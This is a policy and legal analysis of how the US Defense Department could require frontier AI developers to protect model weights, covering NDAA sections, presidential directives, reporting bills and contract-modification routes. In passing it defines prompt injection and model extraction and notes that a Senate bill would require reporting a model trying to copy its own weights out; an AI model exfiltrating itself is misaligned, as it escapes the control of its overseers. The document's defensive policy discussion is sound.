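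The case for wider vetting rests on the risk that foreign governments will put pressure on employees. In a declaration to the court, Michael wrote that Anthropic employs "a large number of foreign nationals", many of them from China, and that this increases the risk if they comply with China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. A government can put pressure even on loyal employees by threatening relatives at home. But Michael also wrote, as quoted in JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, that other major AI developers may have similar workforces and that their security practices and record of trustworthy behaviour reduce the risk. He was defending DoD's treatment of one company, but taken at face value, his argument is that DoD can accept a foreign workforce if the company manages it well.

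One argument against a citizenship rule is that frontier developers recruit from a small international pool, and researchers they had to turn away could take their knowledge to a rival abroad. If losing those researchers slowed the developer, DoD would also get a weaker product. Citizenship is also a crude test, because a foreign service can bribe or blackmail an American. Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to Moscow for years, was a US citizen with a Top Secret clearance.

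Limiting who can copy a model's weights looks more promising than either a citizenship rule or leaving the matter to the company. Most researchers need to run experiments on a model, but few need to copy its weights. A developer could give that ability to a small group, check their backgrounds regardless of nationality, require a second person to approve any transfer, and log what they do. The technology control plan in Part 117 is a partial precedent. It uses badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep non-citizens away from information they are not allowed to see. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would make large AI contractors tell DoD who has access to their weights.

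Background checks may also get faster. DCSA says that AI is taking them from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). However, an agency official said it is still "trying to use AI" for small decisions, which then go to a human. Faster checks would make it easier to vet the few people who can copy a model, but they would not make a foreign researcher eligible for a clearance.

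## New conditions written for AI developers

In December 2025 Congress told DoD to write security requirements for the companies that develop and host its AI, and named model weights among the things to secure. In 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum and an executive order on AI security, and members of Congress proposed several more measures.

Some of these texts would require developers to protect their models with particular defences. Others would only require them to report to DoD on how they guard their models or on what has gone wrong. A company with weak defences can still fully meet a reporting duty. Most of the 2026 proposals in Congress concern reporting. The main law on protection is Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy.

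### What Section 1513 covers

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA requires DoD to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI. DoD must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to require companies to follow those practices. The text of the section is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

The definition of the technology is much broader than anything in the clauses that protect government data. It covers an AI system that DoD has acquired and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. Congress listed source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. These components are covered regardless of who paid for them or whether they have ever been on the same machine as a government file. DoD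 could therefore set requirements for the training cluster, which the existing DFARS clauses mostly don't cover.

The definition excludes any model that DoD has not acquired, however capable. Developers train and test new models for months before anyone can buy them, and a thief would probably prefer the newest one. DoD's requirements would still give an unreleased model some protection if it shared code and machines with a model DoD already uses. A developer might also argue that DoD has not "acquired" a system when it only buys access to a model on someone else's servers. This argument looks weak because Congress included hosting among the activities it wanted DoD to regulate, but DoD could settle the point by stating in the framework that hosted services count.

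The conditions cover companies that enter into "a contract or other agreement" with DoD to develop, deploy, store or host the technology. The phrase "other agreement" includes the 2025 prototype agreements. The DFARS does not govern those agreements, so DoD would also have to take some "similar action", such as instructing agreements officers to include the same terms.

Section 1513 does not require main contractors to pass its requirements on to their suppliers, so it may not cover a developer whose model DoD gets only through another company, such as Palantir. It also does not mention existing agreements.

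### Protection "similar to" a national security system

DoD must match the level of security to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology. It must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

That standard is demanding for a commercial company, but vague, because national security systems range from unclassified services at IL5 to Top Secret networks. A developer might have to run its training cluster under rules like those for IL5, or it might have to train its models on a closed network with cleared staff, which the current clearance rules would not allow for purely commercial research.

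DoD could aim for the same result without copying the methods. Congress left room for this by letting the requirements include components designed specifically for highly capable AI, but it also told DoD to design the extra requirements for all of its software where feasible. Requirements that suit both payroll software and a frontier model would probably leave out controls that matter mainly for model weights.

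The framework must deal with theft, tampering, poisoned training data and counterfeit parts. Its wording on insider threats refers to risks posed to and by "the workforce of the Department of Defense", although the people best placed to copy a developer's weights work for the developer. DoD can still set rules for the developer's employees, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, but Congress did not expressly tell it to.

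Congress also wanted DoD to build the framework on what it already had, including CMMC. But DoD has paused CMMC Level 3, so its contracting officers are not allowed to use it. Unless DoD lifts the pause or builds the framework on something else, it will have to design a tier stricter than Level 3 while Level 3 is still paused.

### Should DoD make developers protect their weights?

Section 1513 requires DoD to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of reducing security risks. DoD must also tailor the requirements to what each company does, so a cloud host and a developer could have different duties.

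*The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), contrasts this balancing test with the AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and her co-authors are probably right that the memo indicates how DoD will strike the balance, although alignment concerns how a model behaves, not whether someone can steal it. They urge Congress to check that DoD's analysis takes the security risks seriously.

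Researchers work with model weights every day, and each security approval they need slows an experiment. If a developer falls behind as a result, DoD gets a worse product. A fixed list of controls could also soon be out of date, since developers often change their hardware and software. Their own engineers may know better than DoD which defence to build next.

But the United States can also lose its lead through theft, so a control that prevents theft protects the advantage that Hegseth wants to gain through speed. DoD can count this benefit under Section 1513, which requires it to consider the country's "technological leadership" as well as its own costs. A common rule would also help careful companies. A developer that restricts its researchers may lose ground to a competitor that doesn't. If DoD imposed the same restrictions on all its frontier suppliers, none would lose ground to another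 by complying.

The case for a duty to protect is strongest for controls that affect few people and make theft much harder, such as limiting who can copy a model's weights. It is weaker for company-wide paperwork, which would slow many more people and might not stop a capable thief.

### A framework without a deadline

The only deadline in Section 1513 required DoD to send the congressional defense committees an update within 180 days of enactment, which Basumallik and colleagues calculate as 16 June 2026. DoD has no deadline for finishing the framework, in which it must set its own timelines and milestones.

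It is unclear whether DoD sent the update, which it did not have to publish. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still listed the framework as something to watch for. They encouraged outside experts to look for chances to contribute, because DoD must seek to work with industry and academia.

A letter from Senator Jim Banks in October suggests that little had changed by then. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that Banks called on DoD to ask frontier developers what counterintelligence measures they had, which assets they considered most sensitive and how they controlled employees' access. DoD would need this information to run a serious framework. It may have had a draft, but the request would be strange if binding requirements were already in force.

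Section 1512 of the same act does have a deadline, but it applies to DoD. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), DoD had 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy for the cybersecurity of the AI it uses. The policy must address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. It must also address malicious code hidden in saved model files. By 31 August 2026, DoD had to report to the House and Senate Armed Services committees on gaps in its practices, including the risks from AI software that staff use without permission. Section 1512 places no duty on contractors and does not require DoD to publish the policy or the report. DoD might later use the policy's standards for testing and auditing when it decides what to demand from suppliers.

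The technical content for the strictest tier could come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states. The guidance would bind developers only if DoD put it into their agreements.

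### Government help under NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, sets policy for AI in military and intelligence work. Under section 4(c), the government offers to help developers with security instead of ordering them to improve it. DoD, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI.

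These partnerships may include joint attack exercises, help from the agencies with vetting staff and securing data centres, and research on defences that private companies can't develop alone. The memorandum also mentions malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a better one. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's ability without access to its weights, so securing the weights does not prevent it.

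Help of this kind could do things that a contract clause can't. A US agency might learn that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of a developer's engineers and warn the developer, which may have no way of finding out itself. Agencies could also help developers vet researchers who can't get a security clearance because they do no classified work. But a company can refuse the help, and the developers with the weakest security might be the least willing to let the NSA look at it.

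Section 5(e) gave the same agencies, except Energy, until 3 October to develop a joint strategy and guidance on baseline AI security practices. Energy has only a coordinating role. The baseline is for the "national security enterprise", which means DoD, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a national security role. It could cover how a developer trains a model, because the memorandum defines AI security as running "from design through deployment". But an agency would have to write the practices into an agreement before a developer had to follow them. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) that it expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

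One of those policies already requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policies. The policy came a few months after the dispute with Anthropic and appears to be as much a response to suppliers as to foreign spies.

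An approval rule for changes would help against tampering, because DoD could test each new version before using it. It would not prevent theft, and the rest of the policy might make theft easier. The surest way to stop a developer from switching off a model is to keep a copy on machines the developer doesn't control. Outside a closed classified network, that would be another copy to protect from theft.

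It is unclear whether the agencies met the October deadline for either task. Section 5(e) required them to submit the guidance to White House officials for review before publication, so the public could not tell a missed deadline from a slow review. Four days after the deadline, Senator Banks wrote his letter calling for closer cooperation between the government and developers. He also asked for a briefing on which DoD offices were responsible for countering insider threats. Any partnerships that had begun by then had not satisfied him.

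### The June executive order

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The legal newsletter Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes the order's voluntary framework, under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The government will use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

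The framework therefore places no new duty on DoD's AI contractors. Those that volunteer will learn more about their models' hacking abilities than about the security of their own computers. An agency that finds a model has dangerous hacking skills might press the developer to guard it better, but the order does not give the agency a way to require this.

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would normally have 30 days to examine a model and could take 30 more. Because this would be a regulation rather than a purchasing condition, a developer could not avoid it by giving up its government contracts.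 But the reviews, like those in Trump's order, would focus on dangerous capabilities rather than how well the company protects its weights.

### Three proposals on reporting and guidance

DoD's existing 72-hour reporting clause does not cover a theft of weights from the training cluster. On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), to close that gap. The bill would apply to companies that provide DoD with frontier models, which the Secretary of Defense would designate. These companies would have to report incidents involving any model they developed, trained or hosted, which on a plain reading includes models DoD has never bought.

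A company would have 72 hours to report the theft of weights, or credible evidence that someone had attempted it. The same limit would apply to poisoned training data, compromised suppliers and attempts by a foreign adversary to gain access through an insider. Gillibrand also included cases in which a model tries to copy its own weights out. The company would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability, or worrying behaviour that it had not already disclosed. DoD would pass the reports to the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, among others, and notify the Armed Services committees within a week.

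In the House, Representative Jackson of Texas took a much lighter approach, proposing guidance on insider threats that no company would have to adopt. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), his proposal for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, would have DoD publish the guidance within 180 days. It would identify the roles and systems that need extra security and recommend ways to vet staff and monitor access. Within a year, DoD would assess the risks and update the guidance.

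Banks and Gillibrand then introduced a joint bill, S. 5601, on 29 September. It draws on the reporting system in Gillibrand's June bill but focuses on insider threats and large suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers companies with DoD contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. Covered companies would tell DoD how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, both when they bid for work and in regular updates.

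| | S. 4656 | House amendment | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of frontier models that DoD designates | Contractors that develop, maintain or run AI for DoD | Large AI contractors, with contracts of at least $100 million in total |
| Report within 72 hours | Theft of weights, foreign attempts at access, poisoned data, compromised suppliers | None | Acute national security risks, such as theft of weights |
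| Report within seven days | Serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | None | Material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour |
| Regular reports | None | None | Security measures, certified at least every 90 days |
| Security guidance | On how to report | Voluntary, on insider threats | Voluntary, on insider threats |
| Contracts already signed | DoD must add the clause within 90 days of enactment | No contract term to add | Rules cover companies that already have contracts |

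Gillibrand's June bill deals most directly with existing contracts, because it would require DoD to add the reporting clause to them. Its reporting section has no rule for companies that refuse. S. 5601 would use regulations that apply to any company that "has entered, or seeks to enter" large contracts, so DoD might not need to reopen each contract.

The $100 million threshold could cause trouble, however, because it is unclear whether it applies to a contract's ceiling or to the money committed. If it applies to ceilings, each of the four 2025 awards to frontier developers would pass it. If it applies to money committed, OpenAI's award, at about $2 million, would fall far short. A developer could then have its model on a classified network without having to report anything. Congress could avoid the problem by stating which figure it means, or by using the model's capability as the test,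 as S. 4656 roughly does.

S. 5601 also covers firms that build products on a frontier developer's model. Such a firm may know little about who has access to the original weights, so its reports would be useful only if the developer agreed to share that information.

### What reporting can and cannot do

Banks told Vincent that his bill would give DoD "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". DoD does need more information, because it can't write sensible requirements under Section 1513 without knowing how developers guard their weights now. A reporting rule is also easier to write than a security standard. If a developer reported that an intruder had altered its training data, DoD could stop using the affected model and other developers could look for the same intruder. Regular reports might also improve security, since a company that has to describe a weak control to its customer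 every 90 days has a reason to fix it.

A company can only report thefts it discovers, and a skilled intelligence service tries to leave no trace, so the most damaging thefts may never trigger the 72-hour reporting requirement. Even a prompt report comes too late to get the weights back. Banks worries about insiders, and his letter cited a former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage for taking confidential AI technology. A duty to report that theft would have helped others respond, but it would not have prevented the theft.

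S. 4656 could also produce too many reports. Large technology companies face constant attempts to break in, and the bill would make developers report credible evidence of attempts to steal model weights. A materially increased capability for cyber attack would also count as worrying behaviour if the developer had not already disclosed it to DoD, so a major new model could trigger a report because it was better at hacking. DoD would have to issue guidance with examples of what to report, and the number of reports would depend largely on that guidance.

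Together, the reports would list who can access the weights at every major developer, which would show a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit. S. 4656 requires DoD to set up procedures to protect the information, but DoD would pass each report to several offices. DoD could reduce the risk by asking for the number of people with access and their roles, and inspecting the names only at the company's site.

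Companies may also search less carefully for intruders if they expect a report to count against them. The reporting section of S. 4656 lacks the protection that the existing DFARS clause gives companies that report. Adding that protection would put little burden on DoD and would probably lead to more honest reports.

Reporting is worth having even before DoD finishes a security framework, but mainly to limit damage and learn what to require. Voluntary guidance is less useful. It could help a developer that wants to improve and doesn't know where to begin, but the companies with the most to fix could ignore it.

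### The fiscal 2027 defence act

Neither Senate bill had become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors' best chance was getting their text added to the defence act for fiscal 2027.

The House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It is unclear whether that version included Jackson's amendment. Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in that summer's House and Senate drafts, but they describe the provisions as covering reports "within DOD", which would not by itself create a duty for developers.

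In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the fiscal 2027 act's future as uncertain because the two parties disagreed over spending and Iran. By 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had agreed to include three measures restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that the final text could appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass the act, and there was no public final text to show whether AI developers would have to report anything.

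If the final text leaves the reporting duty out, Banks and Gillibrand will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Gillibrand will be in the majority, and her party has promised to closely scrutinize the contracts DoD signed in Trump's first two years.

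## The legal ways to change a contract after it is signed

Senator Gillibrand's June bill would require DoD to add a reporting clause to its existing agreements with frontier developers within 90 days. The requirement would bind only DoD, so a developer could refuse the clause unless its contract lets the government add new duties without the developer's consent.

Contracting officers change a signed contract through a modification. A bilateral modification needs both parties' signatures, and a unilateral one needs only the officer's. Officers can make only a few kinds of change alone, so a developer has to agree to most new security conditions.

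### The default for existing contracts

A new regulation normally does not change existing contracts. The rule is in section 1.108(d) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which CIRAS's *When Do FAR Amendments Apply to Solicitations and Contracts?* (2025) quotes in full. Unless the FAR Council specifies otherwise, a change to the FAR applies to solicitations (invitations to bid) that an agency issues on or after its effective date. Contracting officers may also add the change to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", which means the contractor must get something of value in return for a new burden.

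The default that new rules don't apply retroactively can hurt companies too. A bidder called SOFIS had let its entry in the government's register of contractors lapse and wanted to rely on a more lenient registration rule that took effect in November 2024, after the solicitation. The US Court of Federal Claims refused to apply the new rule because FAR amendments are generally not retroactive, according to SmallGovCon's *Be Careful, FAR Updates Generally Not Retroactive, Says COFC*.

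The Department of Homeland Security pushes its officers harder to update old contracts. Under HSAR's *3001.301-71 Effective date*, part of the department's supplement to the FAR, officers must add a new rule to existing contracts when the law requires it and should otherwise consider doing so "where feasible". They still need the legal power to make the change, and whether they have it depends on the contract.

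Courts sometimes read a missing clause into a contract. In *G.L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims held that a mandatory clause applied even though the contract left it out. This doctrine corrects an officer's omission at signing. It might bind a defence contractor to DFARS 252.204-7012 if DoD forgot to include that clause, but it would not bind the contractor to a clause that DoD wrote a year later.

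Congress could impose security requirements without changing any contract by passing a law that binds every frontier developer directly. Agencies would probably owe their suppliers nothing for the cost of complying, because the Supreme Court held in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925) that the government, as a party to a contract, is not liable for its general public acts as a lawmaker.

### Change orders

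A fixed-price contract that follows the ordinary FAR rules lets the contracting officer order changes without the contractor's agreement. This power comes from a 1987 FAR clause, *52.243-1 Changes-Fixed-Price*. The officer sends a written order, and the contractor must carry it out. The contractor then has 30 days to claim an equitable adjustment, which is a change in the price, the delivery schedule or both to reflect the order's effect. If the two sides can't agree on the amount, the contractor can start a formal dispute but must keep working in the meantime.

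An equitable adjustment normally covers the difference between the reasonable cost of the work with and without the change, plus a reasonable profit. Once the parties settle, the contractor signs a release. Under the sample wording in FAR's *Subpart 43.2*, the contractor gives up any further claim for adjustment based on the same facts.

In principle, a change order is the best option for a government that needs to act quickly. The order can take effect on the day it arrives, the government pays, and a contractor that refuses a valid order breaches the contract. But the contracting officer may change only certain things. In a service contract, these are the description of the services and the time and place of performance. In a contract for goods, the officer can change the designs or specifications only of items made specially for the government, and so cannot change those of a commercial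 model.

An officer could use this power to move DoD's queries to a different data centre. The officer might also rewrite the service description to require that answers come from a model on an isolated network. That would work better for DoD's own copy of the model than for the developer's training cluster, where the developer performs no services for DoD.

The change must also fall "within the general scope" of the contract. Courts ask whether the parties could fairly have had such work in mind when they signed. If not, the order is a "cardinal change", which is a breach by the government, and the contractor may refuse to perform. But a contractor that refuses and then loses in court is itself in breach, so most do the work and then claim payment for it.

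Competitors can object as well, because an agency should hold a new competition for work that goes far beyond the original contract. In *AT&T v. Wiltel* (1993), a federal appeals court let GSA add much faster data lines to a telecommunications contract over a rival's objection, because the contract was broad and already provided for upgrades. An AI contract with similar terms would leave more room for later security orders. Without such terms, an order to add a second login factor for the staff who run DoD's service would probably be within the contract's scope, but an order to rebuild the company's research network probably would not.

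The FAR overhaul has kept the power to issue change orders. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 43 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) still has a subpart on them, with slightly different section numbers.

### Commercial contracts

The standard terms for commercial products and services, in FAR 52.212-4, do not let the government change a contract on its own. Paragraph (c) requires the parties to agree to any change in writing. These terms are meant to let companies sell to the government roughly as they sell to other customers, who can rarely change a signed contract without the seller's consent.

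An officer who wants tighter security in a commercial contract has to draft a modification and ask the developer to agree to it. The developer can accept it at no charge, ask for payment or propose weaker terms. Agreement can take a few days if the developer already planned to do the work. If the developer refuses, the existing terms apply until the contract ends or the agency terminates it early.

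Buying AI as a commercial service attracts companies that dislike government rules. It also leaves the agency with little power to respond to a new threat, a drawback the agency may not notice at signing. A contracting officer who foresees this can negotiate a different changes term at the start, when the developer still wants the contract.

### Options, extensions and new orders

Many contracts run for a base year with options for further years. An option gives the agency the right to extend the contract on terms the parties have already agreed to, and the developer can't refuse. But the agency must exercise the option as written, which a federal appeals court confirmed in *New England Tank Industries v. United States* (1988). An officer therefore can't add a new duty when exercising the option.

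Instead, the officer asks the developer to sign a modification first and makes clear that DoD will otherwise let the option lapse. The developer must then decide whether another year of revenue is worth the cost of the new condition. It can ask for a higher price, but it will usually bear some of that cost itself.

Agencies also use renewal to check whether a contractor is meeting its existing duties. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires contracting officers to look up a contractor in a DoD database before they exercise an option. If the contract requires a CMMC level and the contractor lacks a current status at that level, they cannot extend the contract.

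Congress has used renewals to apply new bans to existing suppliers. Section 805 of the defence act for fiscal 2024 bars DoD from signing, renewing or extending contracts with Chinese military companies, as the Department of War's June 2026 version of the deviation explains. Congress could similarly forbid DoD to extend any agreement with an AI developer that had not isolated its weights. The developer could still finish its current term on the old conditions.

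DoD can use this route only when an option comes due. If it learns of a threat a month after exercising a one-year option, it must wait eleven months for the next one. The pressure also works only if DoD can do without the supplier. In September 2026, months after President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, DoD was still moving its classified work to other models. A developer whose model is that hard to replace may doubt that DoD would let an option lapse.

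An agency can put a security condition in its next order under a schedule or other umbrella contract, as long as the condition doesn't conflict with the main contract. This doesn't change orders already placed. A schedule supplier that dislikes the condition can decline to quote for the new order.

### Changing many schedule contracts at once

GSA has thousands of suppliers on its schedules and would struggle to negotiate with each one. Instead, it revises its standing solicitation, in what it calls a refresh, and sends every existing supplier the same modification to accept.

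GSA chose this route for a planned clause on AI. It published the draft on 6 March 2026 and accepted comments until 20 March, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Formal rulemaking is far slower. The FAR Council proposed its government-wide rule on controlled unclassified information in January 2025 and had reached only a second draft by June 2026.

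A mass modification still needs each supplier's agreement. GSA doesn't normally pay for the change, so a supplier has to absorb the cost or seek a price increase under the schedule's rules. A supplier that doesn't accept keeps its old terms for now, but GSA can decline to extend its contract at the next option. That threat is serious for a company that makes most of its sales through the schedule, but much less so for a frontier developer that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere.

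The company that accepts the change may not be the developer. Agencies can buy AI through resellers, and a reseller can sign a promise about model security without any control over the model. It must then persuade the developer to make the same promise in the contract between the two companies.

### Class deviations

Agencies can also act quickly through a class deviation, which can replace a lot of text at once. The Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) withdrew 14 earlier memos and gave officers new wording for FAR Parts 1 to 53.

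An agency can issue a class deviation without contractors' agreement, because it is an instruction to the agency's own staff. It can change the terms of new contracts at once. Friedman (2025), in *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020*, reported that DOD used one to tell contracting officers to immediately stop using a CMMC clause in new contracts, four weeks before a compliance date.

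For existing contracts, a deviation can only tell officers to seek a modification by whatever means each contract allows. When the Department of Defense paused CMMC, for example, its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, issued in July 2026, told officers to change existing contracts and agreements before the next option or at the next scheduled administrative modification. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) says the September deviation, issued about seven weeks later, made the policy an enforceable rule.

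So DoD had to modify contracts one by one even to relax a requirement. Few contractors will object. MeriTalk reported that DoD cited a Small Business Administration estimate of $593,800 for each certification that requires an outside assessment. DoD's procedures do not tell officers to ask for a price cut in return for relaxing the requirement. If DoD used the same method to tighten security, it would be asking companies to spend money, and many of them could refuse.

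Deviations are also easy to reverse. DoD revised its rules on information security in June 2026 and soon had to revise them again, partly because a court had temporarily blocked one of its restrictions on Alibaba. A developer might hesitate to rebuild a data centre around a rule that could change within weeks.

### Other transaction agreements

The 2025 awards to frontier developers were other transaction agreements, which have no standard changes clause, so the two sides write their own. Commonly, either side may propose a change and both must sign it, but the agreements officer may make small administrative changes alone, such as a new payment address. DoD could negotiate for a power like the one in FAR 52.243-1, which lets the government order certain changes without the contractor's consent, but a company that chose this kind of agreement to avoid the FAR would probably resist.

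Changing the contract by mutual agreement can be the quickest way to add an unusual condition. The contracting officer doesn't need a new regulation or an approved clause, so the parties can write terms for model weights that exist nowhere else in federal contracting. They can also split the cost as they like. DoD and OpenAI have already modified their 2025 agreement, at least to move its end date.

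If the developer refuses the condition, the agreement continues unchanged, but DoD doesn't have to add money. DoD had committed only about $2 million of the $200 million ceiling in OpenAI's agreement, so it could offer a large sum for better security without raising the ceiling. DoD can also make the condition part of any follow-on production contract. That would be a stronger incentive than the prototype agreement if the developer expects production to bring in much more revenue.

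### Clauses that refer to an outside standard

A contract can name a standard instead of listing every requirement. The developer's duties may then increase when the standard changes, without anyone signing a modification. This depends on which version of the standard the contract names.

DFARS 252.204-7012 used to require the version of NIST SP 800-171 in force when DoD issued the solicitation. A revision by NIST therefore automatically raised the requirements for later contracts but did not affect contracts already signed. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD’s “Just-in-Time” Class Deviation* (2024) told other defence companies that the requirements were intended to evolve with the threat.

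In spring 2024, NIST was about to publish Revision 3. The clause required whichever revision was current when DoD issued a solicitation, so every solicitation after publication would have required Revision 3, whether or not DoD and its suppliers were ready. On 2 May, DoD issued a class deviation, effective immediately, that specified Revision 2 instead. DoD explained that it needed time to align its "supporting mechanisms" (Department of Defense, 2024). NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May (Clark Hill, *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements*). The law firm Wiley, in *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), described DoD as retaking control over the security requirements in its own contracts.

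Revision 2 still applies. DoD now lists the 2024 deviation among its *2024 Class Deviations (Archived)*, but it wrote Revision 2 into the clause text that its officers have used in 2026. That text remains in effect until DoD withdraws it or moves it into the regulations. It awkwardly keeps older wording that refers to the version in force when DoD invites bids, or another version that the contracting officer authorises, and an officer might read this as permission to accept Revision 3. But DoD treats Revision 2 as the baseline in its July instructions on CMMC, so a general move to Revision 3 looks unlikely for now.

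GSA's January 2026 security guide already requires Revision 3, which has 97 requirements instead of 110 but a broader scope, according to Skadden's *New GSA Guide Imposes Strict Cybersecurity Obligations On Government Contractors* (2026). A developer that holds sensitive data for both GSA and DoD may therefore have to show that it meets two versions of the same standard.

DoD has also tied its strictest controls to a specific version of a standard. CMMC Level 3 still draws on the February 2021 version of NIST SP 800-172, which is aimed at state-backed attackers. NIST finished a revision in May 2026 that added 80 controls, but DoD plans further rulemaking before it adopts the new version, according to Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026).

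A fixed version protects contractors from surprise costs and gives assessors a stable list to check, but a better defence can then exist for years before any contract requires it. For AI, DoD could instead require a developer to follow the department's AI security framework "as amended". Once the framework exists, DoD could add a control to signed agreements by updating it.

The developer would have to accept this arrangement at the start, and it would normally bear the later costs unless the contract provided for an adjustment. A developer would be foolish to accept without limits, but a cap on the yearly cost, a fixed period to comply and a right to leave the contract would make such a clause easier to sign. A developer that then ignored an update within those limits would be breaching the contract it had signed.

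DFARS 252.204-7012 already contains a weaker duty of this kind. A contractor must add security measures beyond NIST SP 800-171 when it "reasonably determines" that a changing environment may require them. The duty can therefore expand as threats change, but the contractor initially decides which measures are needed.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. DoD signs an agreement with a developer for a base year and an option year, with a ceiling of $200 million. After six months, DoD has committed $40 million. It then demands that the developer move every copy of the model's weights, including those on the training cluster, to machines with no direct internet connection. The developer estimates that this will cost $30 million and take nine months. It expects a profit of $12 million in the option year.

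| Route | Who pays | When the weights are isolated | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change order, if the contract has the FAR services clause | DoD pays $33 million, including 10 percent profit | Month 15 | It risks a breach, unless the order is outside the contract's scope |
| Agreed modification, after three months of talks | DoD pays $20 million and the developer $10 million | Month 18 | The old terms continue |
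| Condition of the option, signed in month 12 | The developer pays $30 million, unless DoD raises the price | Month 21 | DoD loses the model after month 12 |
| Update to a standard that the agreement follows "as amended" | The developer pays $30 million | Month 15 | It breaches the agreement |

Of the legal ways to change the contract, the change order is the most likely to end in court. Meeting the demand would cost $33 million, three-quarters of what DoD has committed, and would require rebuilding systems that serve all the developer's customers. DoD might object to paying the full amount for work that benefits other customers. The developer could reply that it would not have done the work without the order.

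An agreed modification takes three months longer but costs DoD $13 million less, because the developer pays part of the cost. The developer might agree to this if it expected the isolation to help it win other customers. DoD's $20 million share fits under the ceiling, but DoD still has to find the money in its budget.

If DoD made isolation a condition of the option, the developer would spend $30 million to earn $12 million, losing $18 million on the option year. It should refuse unless DoD raises the price by at least that much or the developer expects much larger contracts later. Even if the developer agreed, DoD would get only three months of isolation before the agreement ended.

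Using an outside standard changes the contract as quickly as a change order does, and DoD doesn't have to negotiate in month six. But DoD must have included the reference to the standard in the agreement at the start, and a careful developer would have charged for the risk or capped its costs below $30 million.

DoD should usually pay for a modification when it wants to change an agreement it has already signed. It should save the moving standard for new agreements, where the developer can price the risk before signing. The actual commitments may be too small for either approach to work easily. DoD had committed $2 million to OpenAI by March 2026, and a $30 million demand would cost 15 times that amount.

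### Understandings outside the contract

The White House can also ask developers to improve their security without changing any contract. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that it was working with companies on secret safety measures in August 2026. Companies were offering ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

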